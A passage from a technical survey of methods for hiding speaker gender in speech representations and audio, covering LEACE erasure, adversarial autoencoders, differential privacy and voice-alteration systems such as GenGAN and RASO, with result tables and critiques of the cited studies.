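The worked example suggests how a layer can make gender linearly detectable again after erasure. The non-linear steps in a transformer layer can compute something close to the absolute value of *x*₂. Because the variances are unequal, that absolute value averages 0.36 for women and 1.07 for men, and a linear probe can detect gender from the difference. Consistent with this, a non-linear probe could still detect gender in the erased input of the early layers.

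Krishnan and colleagues also argue that the final step from vectors to letters removes any non-linear trace of gender left after the last layer, because that step is linear. This doesn't follow, since a linear step can preserve a difference in variance. Someone might still be able to infer gender from the recogniser's letter scores.

The table gives the WER with gender erased at every layer.

| Model and test set | Original WER | WER after erasure | Relative increase |
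|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, LibriSpeech | 2.76% | 2.77% | 0.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0, TIMIT | 23.96% | 24.18% | 0.9% |
| HuBERT, LibriSpeech | 2.07% | 2.90% | 40% |
| HuBERT, TIMIT | 19.23% | 21.57% | 12% |

The paper's abstract calls the effect on transcription "minimal", which is fair for wav2vec 2.0 but not for HuBERT. On LibriSpeech, HuBERT made about eight more errors per thousand words and went from being more accurate than wav2vec 2.0 to less accurate. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* describes the effect as small when the erasure is applied to the final layers, but these figures come from erasing at every layer. Erasing only at the final layers might well add fewer errors, but the paper doesn't report that test.

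HuBERT's extra errors don't prove that it uses gender to transcribe speech. The removed directions may also have carried information about speech sounds, since formants depend on both the speaker's gender and the sound being spoken. Editing every layer could also have caused damage that added to the errors. Belrose and colleagues controlled for such damage in language models by erasing random directions. This barely affected performance, while erasing part-of-speech information seriously harmed it. Krishnan and colleagues report neither this kind of control nor separate error rates for men and women.

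They also fitted LEACE to individual frames but probed the average of each recording's frames. Men and women can have the same average over all frames but different averages over recordings, because recordings vary in length. Suppose there are two recordings of men, one with 300 frames that average 0 in some direction and one with 100 frames that average 4. The men's average is 1 over frames but 2 over recordings. If every woman's recording averages 1, LEACE has no difference to remove, but a probe on recordings can still use the difference between 2 and 1.

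This probably mattered little for Krishnan and colleagues, whose probes were near chance. It may have mattered in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), which fitted LEACE to individual chest X-ray records and then probed each patient's average. For one encoder, a linear probe still detected the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.68 (0.5 is chance), and a neural network reached 0.99. The paper gives the mismatch between records and averages as one possible reason for the linear result.

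### Erasure on new data

He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE must perform at chance, so the result is no evidence that LEACE removes gender for other speakers. Krishnan and colleagues write that they trained each eraser "over every data point", so it is unclear whether they included the test speakers.

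Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, tested erasure on new data. They used one set of data to find the directions that represent an attribute, a second to train probes and a third to test them. They then took four measurements:

- Retention is a probe's accuracy on the attribute when it has only the chosen directions. High is good.
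- Leakage is a probe's accuracy on the attribute after those directions have gone. Low is good.
- Purity is a probe's error on a second attribute when it has only the chosen directions. High is good.
- Interference is a probe's error on the second attribute after erasure. Low is good.

Leakage measures how much gender information remains after erasure, and interference measures how much the erasure damages other information. Retention and purity describe the part that is removed. The table gives the percentages for LEACE, with the best possible value in brackets. The first row concerns gender in text, and the other two concern speech but not gender.

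| Erased attribute | Second attribute | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, in BERT's text vectors | Profession | 99.3 (99.1) | 58.6 (53.5) | 70.0 (70.0) | 26.5 (25.3) |
| Speaker identity, in HuBERT | Speech sounds | 48.9 (79.9) | 54.4 (2.7) | 88.3 (92.2) | 12.5 (12.2) |
| Speech sounds, in HuBERT | Speaker identity | 82.6 (87.8) | 29.6 (7.8) | 94.3 (97.3) | 21.2 (20.1) |

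After LEACE was applied to text representations, a linear probe predicted gender on new biographies about five points better than guessing. In a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, leakage rose to 68.5%. Removing the directions used by a logistic regression classifier was much less effective. Retention was 99.3%, but leakage was 98.7% because the vectors also encoded gender in other directions. This redundancy helps explain why null-space projection needs so many rounds.

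For speaker identity, Naowarat and colleagues found the directions to erase using 40 LibriSpeech speakers and tested the erasure on 40 others. A probe identified the new speakers 54.4% of the time after erasure, compared with 79.9% before. When the directions came from the same recordings that trained the probe, its accuracy fell to chance, so the leakage occurred because the directions didn't fully carry over to new speakers.

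Using 1,172 speakers helped, but removing a small set of directions was still not enough. Removing 40 directions left leakage at 39.7%. Removing 500 of HuBERT's 768 directions reduced it to 6.9% but raised the error on speech sounds from 12.2% to 17.1%. Removing 700 reduced leakage to 3.7% and raised the error to 36.6%. HuBERT therefore doesn't encode speaker identity in a small set of directions that generalizes to new speakers.

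Gender should be easier to erase than identity, because new speakers belong to the same two gender categories as before, while each one is a new category for an identity probe. LEACE still has to estimate the average representations of men and women from a sample of speakers. With 20 speakers of each gender, the standard error of the difference between the averages in any one direction is about 0.32 times the standard deviation between speakers. With 125 of each, about the number in Krishnan and colleagues' LibriSpeech training set, it is 0.13. Small errors in hundreds of directions can add up to enough for a probe to detect gender. More recordings of the same people would help little, because the uncertainty comes mainly from the number of speakers.

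### Averages that cancel across groups

LEACE equalises the average representations of men and women over a whole dataset, but differences can remain within parts of it. Suppose a company's sales and support departments each have 50 men and 50 women, with one recording per person. Along one direction of the representation, the women average 1 in sales and −1 in support, and the men average −1 in sales and 1 in support. Both genders average 0 across the company, so LEACE has nothing to remove there. Anyone who knows which department a recording came from can still use that direction to predict gender.

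Ravfogel and colleagues recognised this problem in 2020 and trained each classifier within one randomly chosen profession. He, Li and colleagues measured it using 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. After LEACE, the erased attribute was still detectable within groups in all four encoders they tested. Their variant of LEACE equalises the averages within each group, but fitting it requires labels for both attributes. In speech, it would be sensible to check telephone and studio recordings separately, and to do the same for each language and age group.

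### When to use linear erasure, and signs that it has failed

Linear erasure suits an organisation that controls how the erased vectors are used. If only a fixed linear classifier uses them, removing linear gender information is most of what matters. The method also takes little computation, so it is a practical baseline for judging more elaborate methods. It is a poor choice for vectors that will be shared outside the organisation, because recipients can train a nonlinear classifier on them that may still recover gender.

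LEACE may remove information that a task needs if the task's labels are correlated with gender. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE to keep the covariance between the vectors and the task label unchanged. This protects the task but may also preserve some of the link with gender that the organisation wanted to remove.

Erasure is also an unreliable way to make a system fairer. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT, the typical gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors brought the gap back up to 0.158. In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) partly removed accent from a speech recogniser, and both the overall WER and the gap between accents grew. Accent affects speech sounds more directly than gender does, but this result is still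 a reason to measure error rates for men and women after erasing gender.

The signs of failure point to different causes. Each test needs speakers who contributed nothing to fitting the eraser or training the probe.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe beats the majority baseline | Too few speakers, or a mismatch between frames and averages | Fit on more speakers, using the same kind of vector that the recipient will get |
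| A linear probe fails but a neural network succeeds | Men's and women's vectors differ in more than their averages | A non-linear method, or don't release the vectors |
| Probes fail overall but succeed on one type of recording | Differences cancel across groups | Equalise the averages within each group |
| Gender reappears after the next layer | Non-linear steps have restored a difference in averages | Erase again at the layer whose output will be used |
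| WER rises more than after erasing a random direction | The removed direction also carries information about speech sounds | Erase at fewer layers, or at a later one |

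## Training a network to hide gender in speaker embeddings

Linear erasure can leave traces of gender that a non-linear classifier still detects. Adversarial training is meant to remove those traces too, by training a network so that a second network can't predict gender from its output. Researchers have mainly tried this on speaker embeddings, for uses such as logging in to a bank by voice. The user's phone computes an embedding, alters it to hide gender and sends it to the bank, which must still be able to check who is speaking. A classifier trained on ordinary embeddings usually fails to predict gender from the altered ones, but a new classifier trained on altered embeddings often succeeds.

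### Why hiding gender makes verification harder

Gender helps a verification system reject impostors because men's and women's voices are easy to tell apart. If half of all impostors differ in gender from the account holder, and the system rejects all of these but accepts 4% of the others, it accepts 2% of impostors overall. If hiding gender makes the different-gender impostors as hard to reject as the others, the overall rate doubles to 4%. Some loss of accuracy is therefore hard to avoid, but the added errors should be mostly between speakers of different genders. If errors also rise between speakers of the same gender, the method has probably damaged other information about the voice.

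*Investigating the contribution of speaker attributes to speaker separability* (Luu, Renals and Bell, 2022) measured how much gender contributes to telling speakers apart. An x-vector network with 64-dimensional embeddings was trained to push gender into the first dimension and out of the other 63. Dropping the first dimension raised the verification EER from 6.68% to 7.63%, a relative increase of 14.2%. Dropping one dimension from an ordinary embedding raised the EER by only 1.8% on average. The gender dimension may also have held finer differences in pitch, which help to tell two women apart, so the 14.2% figure could overstate how much hiding only the binary label would raise the EER.

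### An autoencoder with an opponent

Noé, Mohammadamini and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Disentanglement of Speaker Representation for Attribute-Driven Privacy Preservation*, left the x-vector extractor unchanged and trained a small autoencoder to alter its output. An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it. This one works with two classifiers:

1. A ready-made classifier estimates the probability that the x-vector comes from a woman.
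2. The encoder compresses the x-vector to 128 numbers.
3. An adversarial classifier predicts the speaker's sex from those 128 numbers.
4. The decoder rebuilds the x-vector from the 128 numbers and the probability from step 1.

The decoder gets the speaker's sex from step 1, so it doesn't need to find it in the 128 numbers. Training alternates between reducing two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}} = -\log p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{autoencoder}} = 1 - \cos(\hat{x}, x) - \log(1 - p)$$

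Here *p* is the probability that the adversarial classifier assigns to the correct sex, *x* is the original x-vector, and *x̂* is the rebuilt one. The classifier's loss falls as its predictions improve. The autoencoder's loss falls as the rebuilt vector gets closer to the original and as the classifier's predictions get worse.

After training, the user sets the probability from step 1 to 0.5 for every recording, so the decoder builds a vector for a voice of undetermined sex. Noé and colleagues tested this on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube. They don't say who assigned its labels, but public records are a likely source. The table gives the AUC of a ready-made sex classifier and the EER for speaker verification.

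| X-vectors | AUC for sex | Verification EER |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 1.72% |
| Rebuilt with the estimated probability | 0.97 | 2.89% |
| Rebuilt with 0.5 | 0.55 | 2.36% |

Verification was better with 0.5 than with the estimated probability, so Noé and colleagues attribute most of the loss to imperfect rebuilding. They don't report the EER separately for men and women.

The paper also reports that the average information each number in the x-vector carried about sex fell from 0.19 to 0.019 bits. This drop doesn't show that sex is hidden, because a classifier needs only one bit to identify a binary label, and weak traces across an x-vector's 512 numbers could together reveal a speaker's sex. The paper warns that an attacker who has protected vectors and knows the speakers' sex might train a new classifier that succeeds.

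### What a new classifier recovered

A year later, the same group ran that test in *A bridge between features and evidence for binary attribute-driven perfect privacy* (Noé, Nautsch and colleagues, 2021). They called their earlier evaluation potentially misleading because it only showed that the protection could fool one existing classifier. This time they trained a new classifier on protected x-vectors from 71 speakers and tested it on 49 others. Their measure is 0 when the classifier's scores separate the sexes perfectly and 1 when the scores carry no information about sex.

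| Protection | Cost for the new classifier | Verification EER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 1.72% |
| Removing one linear direction | 0.58 | – |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 0.74 | 2.36% |
| Normalising flow | 0.96 | 2.11% |

The adversarial autoencoder had scored 0.99 against the ready-made classifier. The drop to 0.74 means a good deal of information about sex remained.

The normalising flow did better on both measures. It is a network that can be run backwards to rebuild its input exactly. It is trained so that the first number in its output holds the evidence about sex (the logarithm of how much more likely the vector is for one sex than the other) and the remaining numbers hold everything else. Setting the first number to zero and running the network backwards gives the protected vector. The result is promising, but the attack was trained on only 71 speakers, and an attacker with data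 from thousands might recover more.

Some researchers claim to hide gender without running such a test. In *Speaker De-identification System using Autoencoders and Adversarial Training*, Espinoza-Cuadros, Perero-Codosero and colleagues (2020) trained an autoencoder against classifiers for gender, accent and identity. They say it suppresses all three, but they report results only for speaker verification and transcription.

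### Adding noise for differential privacy

Chouchane, Kerenciler and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Adversarial Auto-Encoder to Protect Gender in Voice Biometrics*, applied a similar autoencoder to ECAPA-TDNN embeddings, which have largely replaced x-vectors, but it barely hid gender. Even a classifier trained only on ordinary embeddings identified gender with an AUC of 0.98. Chouchane and colleagues suspect that the newer embeddings represent speakers too well. Another possible reason is that their decoder, as they describe it, receives no separate input for gender, so it can rebuild the original embedding accurately only if the encoder passes gender on.

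They then added random noise to the compressed vector, which allowed them to offer differential privacy. A random procedure *M* satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two inputs *x* and *x′* and any set of outputs *S*,

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in S]$$

When ε is small, any two voices would produce a given output with nearly equal probability, so the output reveals little about which voice it came from. To achieve this, the system first shrinks any compressed vector whose absolute values add up to more than 18.35. It then adds noise to each of the vector's 64 numbers, drawn from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell-like curve) with a scale of up to 2 × 18.35/ε.

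The ε that sets the noise level can differ between training and use, and a smaller ε means more noise. The table shows the trade-off for a system trained with ε = 15.

| Noise in use | AUC for gender | Verification EER |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings, no protection | nearly 1 | 1.1% |
| None | 0.55 | 8.1% |
| ε = 35 | 0.55 | about 10% |
| ε = 15 | 0.50 | about 28% |

Training with less noise (ε = 20) hid gender less well. The AUC was 0.76 with no noise added in use and 0.68 with noise at ε = 40, where the EER was again about 10%. Even the setting in the table with the fewest verification errors produces about seven times as many as the original embeddings, which is a large increase for a bank.

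The formal guarantee is also nearly meaningless at these values of ε. An attacker who starts with even odds can be at most *e*^ε/(1 + *e*^ε) certain of a speaker's gender. Keeping that limit below 60% requires an ε of about 0.4 or less. At ε = 15 the limit is 99.99997%, and without noise there is no guarantee. Any protection therefore has to be demonstrated by testing, but Chouchane and colleagues tested only an attacker who trained a classifier on unprotected embeddings. They also don't report verification errors by gender.

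### Suppressing gender while fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0

In their other 2023 study, Chouchane and colleagues changed the encoder itself. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 to identify the speakers in VoxCeleb2, averaging the frame vectors of each recording into one embedding. In one version, a linear gender classifier also took the embedding as input, and gradient reversal trained the encoder to increase the classifier's error. The speaker and gender losses had equal weight. For comparison, another version kept the gender classifier but removed the reversal, so training encouraged the encoder to represent gender.

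| Fine-tuned for | EER, all | EER, men | EER, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker only | 2.36% | 3.12% | 3.05% |
| Speaker and gender | 3.23% | 4.22% | 4.21% |
| Speaker, with gender suppressed | 3.89% | 4.98% | 5.26% |

More than half of the overall increase also occurred in the version that encouraged gender information, so much of the damage seems to come from dividing training between two tasks rather than from hiding gender. Suppressing gender left women with slightly more errors than men, though the test set had only 15 women and 25 men.

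An ignorant attacker, who applies a classifier trained on the speaker-only embeddings, had an AUC of 0.97 on those embeddings and 0.47 on the protected ones. A semi-informed attacker, who retrains the classifier on embeddings protected by the same method, had an AUC of 0.96, so the fine-tuning hid almost no gender information from anyone with access to the model.

The verification errors are already a sign that the embeddings still carry gender. The overall EER is lower than the EER for either gender, presumably because it includes mixed-gender pairs, which are easier to tell apart. If the embeddings no longer carried gender, these pairs would be about as hard as the others and the overall EER would be close to 5%, but it was 3.89%.

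### How an encoder defeats a classifier and keeps the information

Adversarial training rewards the encoder when the classifier gets gender wrong, even if the embedding still encodes gender. In the autoencoder's loss, the term −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct gender, is 0.69 when the classifier is guessing (*p* = 0.5) but only 0.01 when it is confidently wrong (*p* = 0.01). Gradient reversal has the same flaw, because it trains the encoder to increase the classifier's error, which is higher when the classifier is confidently wrong than when it is guessing.

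Suppose the classifier predicts "woman" whenever a certain number in the vector is positive, and that number is +1 for women and −1 for men. The encoder can reduce its loss by flipping the sign. Every prediction is then wrong, but gender is as easy to recover as before. Once the classifier has adjusted, the encoder can flip the sign again or move gender to another number. If the classifier were fully retrained before each change to the encoder, these changes wouldn't reduce the encoder's loss; only removing gender information would. In practice, the two networks are updated in small steps, in turn or together, so the classifier can lag behind the encoder.

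Chouchane and colleagues found signs of such a move in a plot of their embeddings. Men and women still formed separate groups after adversarial training, but along rotated directions. A new classifier easily learns these directions, even though one trained on the old directions fails.

The classifier's training curve can show whether it has fallen behind the encoder. If no gender information remains, the classifier does best by giving every speaker the same probability of being a woman, equal to the share of women in the data. About 61% of the speakers in the VoxCeleb2 training data are men. If the recordings have a similar balance, a classifier without gender information should settle at 61% accuracy and a loss of about 0.67. The gender classifier of Chouchane and colleagues ended at 47% accuracy, which is close to 50% but worse than always answering "man", so it had probably fallen behind.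 A curve that keeps swinging, or a loss well above that of a constant guess, suggests the same problem.

A simple check is to freeze the encoder and continue training the classifier. If its accuracy on new speakers rises, the embeddings still encode gender. But adversarial training may have left the classifier stuck in a poor state, so training a new probe from scratch is safer. *TEMPER*, the study of face recognition, trains its attackers only after finalizing the removal method, and they share no parameters with the classifier used in training.

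### Attempts since then

Adversarial training can sometimes hide gender from a newly trained classifier. When Luu and colleagues removed the number reserved for gender from the embedding, a new classifier's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 67.1%, below the 70.8% it would get by always guessing the more common gender. Without the adversary, accuracy stayed at 98.3%. The method worked when they trained the speaker network from scratch with the adversary, but failed when they added the adversary to an already trained network. They suggest that this explains the weak results on existing x-vectors. They also gave the adversary 20 times the weight of the speaker loss, which may matter as much. The EER rose from 4.22% for the ordinary network to 7.63%, although some of that increase came from separating nationality as well.

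*Privacy-oriented Manipulation of Speaker Representations* (Teixeira, Abad and colleagues, 2023) reports the most favourable results, with near-chance classification of sex by both ignorant and informed attackers and little effect on speaker verification. Its autoencoder replaces the encoder's output with entries from a learned list, which limits how much information can pass through. Training combines an adversarial classifier with a penalty on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

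*WavShape* (Baser, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2025) relies on mutual information alone. A small network compresses Whisper embeddings from 512 numbers to 64 and is trained to keep information about age and remove information about gender. On Common Voice, the AUC of newly trained gender classifiers fell by about 26%, so if it started near 1, it was still about 0.74. A second network estimates the mutual information during training, and when that network is weak, its estimate is too low. Gender information can then remain even though the estimate is low, much as it can with a weak classifier in adversarial training. The paper doesn't compare its method with adversarial training. It measures usefulness by age prediction, so the result doesn't show whether the compressed embeddings would still work for voice login.

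A newer test of gradient reversal had discouraging results. In *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings*, Olijslager, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained embeddings on Common Voice without speaker labels and suppressed gender, age and accent together. At the strongest setting, gender accuracy fell from 90% to 67% with a newly trained linear probe and from 91% to 70% with a non-linear one. The verification EER doubled from 20% to 40%.

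Even the fall to 67% is hard to interpret, because about 80% of the speakers were men and always answering "man" would score higher than either probe. Averaging the accuracy for men and for women would have made the result easier to interpret. The scores for the two weakest settings also match the unprotected model's validation and test scores to the last digit, which suggests a copying error.

On a second dataset, the non-linear probe scored exactly 53.43% at every setting and from every random start, while a linear probe reached 62% at the weakest setting. The non-linear probe was probably predicting the same gender for every speaker, a fault in the test that could be mistaken for perfect privacy.

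Olijslager and colleagues also split the embedding into one part for demographic traits and another for the rest of the voice. They call this their most successful way to reduce leakage, but speaker verification using the second part was close to chance, so that part was nearly useless for identifying speakers.

Zheng, Larson and Bäckström (2026), in *Transparent Exchange of Speaker Attributes*, argue that the difficulty is fundamental because traits such as gender, accent and emotion share acoustic cues. They propose separating the signal by frequency and time scale before separating the traits, but have not yet tested whether this gives better control.

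### Compared with linear erasure

Linear erasure takes far less work because it doesn't require balancing training against an adversarial classifier. An adversarial autoencoder is small but needs careful tuning, and fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 means retraining a large encoder.

LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers can't recover gender from the data used to fit it, and adversarial training doesn't guarantee even that. Differential privacy can limit what any classifier infers, but only with far more noise than the amounts that already ruined speaker verification.

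Adversarial training can remove non-linear traces of gender that LEACE leaves. In a 2021 test by Noé and colleagues, an adversarial autoencoder outperformed a linear method, scoring 0.74 to the linear method's 0.58. But that linear method removed only the direction that best separates the sexes, so LEACE might have done better.

The damage to verification is harder to compare, because Noé and colleagues give no EER for the linear method. Results on text suggest that stronger removal does more damage. When Saillenfest and Lemberger erased gender from word vectors, LEACE barely changed the score on a standard word-similarity test, from 0.70 to 0.69, while two non-linear methods that hid gender far better lowered it to 0.57 and 0.58.

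It therefore makes sense to try LEACE first and measure both the verification EER and how well a newly trained non-linear classifier predicts gender for new speakers. Training a network is worth the extra effort only if it hides gender better from that classifier at a similar EER. The normalising flow is a better candidate than the adversarial autoencoder, since it did better on both measures in the one study that compared them.

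## Changing the audio so that it no longer signals gender

Erasing gender from vectors helps only if the recipient can work with vectors. A call-centre supervisor has to listen to the call, and an online transcription service runs its own encoder on the sound it receives. In both cases the sender has to change the audio. This is harder than changing vectors, because the altered recording has to conceal gender from encoders the sender has never seen, and often from human listeners too.

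### Shifting pitch and formants

The simplest methods need no neural network. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *No Pitch Left Behind*, used one to make up for a shortage of women's voices in the training data of a speech recogniser. Their program made some of the men's recordings sound female and some of the women's sound male, with two operations:

- To move the formants, it speeds the recording up by a factor of 1.2 for a female target or slows it down by a factor of 0.8 for a male one, which multiplies every frequency. It then restores the original F0 and duration.
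- To move the pitch, it uses pitch-synchronous overlap-add (PSOLA). This cuts the sound wave into short overlapping pieces, one for each cycle of the vocal folds, and puts them closer together to raise F0 or further apart to lower it. Repeating or dropping pieces keeps the duration right. The pieces keep their shape, so the formants stay roughly where they were.

To hide gender, the same operations can move a voice to the midpoint between men and women. Take a man with a median F0 of 120 Hz and a second formant of 1,450 Hz. On the semitone scale, the midpoint between 120 Hz and the average woman's 200 Hz is the geometric mean:

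$$\sqrt{120 \times 200} \approx 155 \text{ Hz}, \qquad \frac{155}{120} \approx 1.29$$

Multiplying his whole F0 curve by 1.29 raises it by 4.4 semitones and preserves the melody. His formants need half of a 1.2 shift, which is a factor of √1.2, or 1.095, and moves the second formant to 1,588 Hz. A woman with an F0 of 200 Hz needs the inverse formant factor, 0.91, and a pitch ratio of 0.77. The program can calculate the pitch ratio from the recording alone, but it needs a gender label or a good measurement of the formants to choose between 1.095 and 0.91.

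Multiplying all the formants by a single factor can't put each one midway between the male and female averages. It would move the average man's F1 from 473 to 518 Hz and his F3 from 2,609 to 2,858 Hz, while the midpoints are 554 and 2,759 Hz. His F3 would still be 5.5 times his F1, compared with 4.5 times for the average woman, and a classifier could use that difference. The shift also leaves the speaking rate, the relative size of the pitch movements, most of the breathiness, the pronunciation and the words unchanged. A speaker who mentions "my time as an altar boy" would still reveal his gender.

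Shifting only the pitch does very little to hide a speaker's sex. *Hiding speaker's sex in speech using zero-evidence speaker representation* (Noé, Miao and colleagues, 2022) used PSOLA pitch shifting as a baseline. The shift raised the EER of a sex classifier only from 3.7% to 6.3% and didn't change the perceived sex enough to mislead listeners.

Speaking style also affects whether listeners hear a voice as male or female. *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (Koutsogiannaki, Mc Dowall and Agiomyrgiannakis, 2024) raised the pitch of two synthetic male voices to about 166 Hz. A second version converted recordings of a synthetic female voice to each male voice's timbre, keeping the female voice's melody and timing, and raised the pitch by the same amount. Thirty-five listeners then labelled the voices male or female. For one of the two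 voices, answers did not differ significantly from those for ordinary male voices when only the pitch was raised, but they differed from those for both male and female voices when the female speaking style was added. The conversion may also have left some of the female voice's timbre in the sound, so the effect may not be due to style alone.

### Ambiguous, random or opposite

An altered voice can sound ambiguous, randomly male or female, or always like the opposite gender. Always switching hides the speaker's gender only until someone learns of it and reverses every guess.

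Random switching avoids this. Gaido, Fucci and colleagues (2023), in *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models*, used the pitch and formant shift on training data to make a translation system follow a separate gender tag and ignore the voice. When they switched half of the recordings, the apparent gender of a voice no longer predicted the tag. When they switched 80%, it predicted the tag backwards, so a classifier that reversed its guesses would be right about 80% of the time. (The technique helped the translations little. In a system fine-tuned from an existing one, accuracy on women's words rose from 66.8% to 69.3% with 80% switched and fell to 56.0% with half.)

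Random switching protects privacy only if an attacker can't tell which voices were switched. Fucci and colleagues' random policy shifted the formants only when it changed the speaker's apparent gender. This is harmless in training data, but an attacker who could detect the shift would know which gender guesses to reverse. Every recording should therefore go through the same processing, whatever its target gender.

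Noé and colleagues prefer an ambiguous voice because they want to give an attacker no evidence rather than fool one, though they concede that random targets might score better in their tests. But random targets can also give an attacker no evidence. If men and women are equally likely to come out sounding female, a female-sounding voice doesn't reveal the speaker's gender. The better argument for ambiguity is that it doesn't present people as a gender they may object to, which could matter a good deal to a transgender caller. However, in listening tests for *Generating Multilingual Gender-Ambiguous Text-to-Speech Voices* (2022), male-sounding synthetic voices scored higher for naturalness than ambiguous ones, perhaps because listeners find a voice of unclear gender less plausible.

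### GenGAN and the zero-evidence pipeline

A neural network can change many cues at once. Moving WavLM vectors along their main direction and resynthesizing the audio changes mostly pitch, so systems designed to hide gender change more than pitch.

*Generating gender-ambiguous voices for privacy-preserving speech recognition* (Stoidis and Cavallaro, 2022) presents GenGAN, which works on a spectrogram with 80 frequency bands. A generator network receives the spectrogram, random noise and a gender value close to 0.5, between the labels 0 and 1 used for real speakers. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict the true label for real spectrograms and the in-between value for generated ones. The generator's loss combines the squared difference between the generated and original spectrograms with a term based on the discriminator's prediction. A vocoder (MelGAN) then turns the generated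 spectrogram into sound.

Stoidis and Cavallaro's alteration lowered a ready-made gender classifier's accuracy on LibriSpeech from 91.4% to 53.6%. They assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the alteration, and they ran no listening test. "Gender-ambiguous" therefore describes only the classifier's accuracy, which may have fallen because the classifier gave almost every altered voice the same label.

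The pipeline of Noé and colleagues takes speech apart and changes the parts they expected to carry sex:

1. A pitch tracker extracts the F0 curve.
2. A version of HuBERT, fine-tuned to represent speech sounds, produces content vectors.
3. An ECAPA-TDNN network produces a speaker embedding.
4. The normalising flow from the group's earlier work sets the number that holds the evidence about sex to zero.
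5. The program shifts and rescales the F0 curve so that its mean and standard deviation lie halfway between the averages for men and women.
6. A vocoder, HiFi-GAN, builds new speech from the three parts.

"Zero evidence" refers to Bayes' rule, which states how a listener who hears *x* should update a belief:

$$\frac{P(\text{man} \mid x)}{P(\text{woman} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{man})}{P(x \mid \text{woman})} \times \frac{P(\text{man})}{P(\text{woman})}$$

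The number in step 4 is the logarithm of the middle ratio. When it is zero, the ratio is 1 and the listener's belief stays the same. If 70% of callers are men, the listener should still think there is a 70% chance that this caller is a man.

The guarantee covers the embedding at best, and the finished audio fell well short of it. A classifier trained on ordinary speech had an EER of 29%, and one retrained on altered speech had 24%. Much of the remaining gender information seems to have come from outside the embedding. When Noé and colleagues gave the vocoder the same average speaker embedding for everyone, the retrained classifier still had an EER of 21%. The embedding couldn't reveal anything there, and the mean and spread of F0 were fixed, so the information must have come through the content vectors, the shape of the pitch curve or the timing. Noé and colleagues assumed that the content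 vectors carry no information about sex, but this is doubtful because ordinary HuBERT vectors carry gender information in almost every frame.

The full pipeline keeps speakers distinguishable, which helps the recipient of a recorded meeting follow who is talking. Its EER for speaker verification was 13% for women and 10% for men, compared with about 40% for both when all speakers shared one average embedding.

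Nineteen native English speakers rated the altered voices from 1 (male) to 5 (female). The average was close to the neutral 3 for both sexes, but the ratings varied widely, so some individual voices still sounded male or female.

### RASO

*Reference-free Adversarial Sex Obfuscation in Speech* (Qu, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to change pitch and formants together. The system, RASO, also starts with an 80-band spectrogram. An encoder compresses the spectrogram in a way meant to preserve the words, while two branches handle the cues to the speaker's sex.

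The formant branch rescales the lower 40 bands:

$$X_{\text{mod}} = X \odot (1 + W\,s(y))$$

Here *X* is the spectrogram, *y* is the speaker's sex label, *s*(*y*) is a list of 64 learned numbers for that label, and *W* turns the list into one adjustment per band. The symbol ⊙ means each band is multiplied by its own factor. If a band's adjustment is −0.2, its values fall by 20% throughout the recording. This step resembles a graphic equaliser with one setting for men and another for women. An equaliser can weaken a formant but can't move it to another frequency, so any movement must come from later layers.

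The pitch branch multiplies the F0 curve by the ratio of a neutral mean to the speaker's own mean. The neutral mean starts at 150 Hz, so at first a speaker averaging 120 Hz gets a ratio of 1.25 and one averaging 200 Hz gets 0.75. After each training batch, the program updates it:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = 0.99\,\mu_{\text{old}} + 0.01\,\bar{f}_{\text{batch}}$$

A batch averaging 170 Hz would move it from 150 to 150.2 Hz. Over many batches it settles near the average of the training data, which came from 482 men and 439 women.

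Further layers combine the outputs of the two branches with the compressed content and produce a new spectrogram. Training minimises a weighted sum of six losses:

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Spectrograms that a discriminator can tell from real speech | 1 |
| Sex ambiguity | Confident predictions by a sex classifier | 5 |
| Content | Changes in the features that a speech recogniser computes | 10 |
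| Pitch | A mean F0 away from the neutral one, or a changed melody | 2 |
| Formants | F1 to F3 with a different mean or spread from the mixed-sex training data | 1 |
| Cycle | Failure to recover the original after converting the altered voice back | 10 |

The weights don't rank the losses by importance, because each loss has its own scale.

The sex classifier is a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model whose weights stay frozen. If it gives a probability *p* that the speaker is male, its uncertainty is the entropy

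$$H(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which peaks at 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0.06 when *p* is 0.99. RASO's training maximises this. (The loss formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign and would reward confidence, but the text makes the intention clear.) Entropy is a better target than the classifier's error, because the generator gains nothing by making the classifier confidently wrong.

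Freezing the classifier creates a different weakness, since the generator only has to produce speech that this one model can't classify by sex. Qu and colleagues tested an ignorant attacker using the same classifier, so the EER of 55% is weak evidence that the speech hides sex, although a retrained classifier also did poorly, with an EER of 47%. The cycle loss may also weaken privacy. It rewards altered speech that keeps enough detail to rebuild the original when the generator gets the sex label back, and some of that detail could be correlated with sex.

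RASO needs the speaker's sex as an input, so the sender has to store it, ask for it or guess it from the voice. A wrong or unsuitable label selects the wrong equaliser setting. If a transgender woman with a deep voice is labelled "female", the formant branch applies changes learned from voices unlike hers. The paper doesn't test such speakers.

### When anonymisation hides gender too

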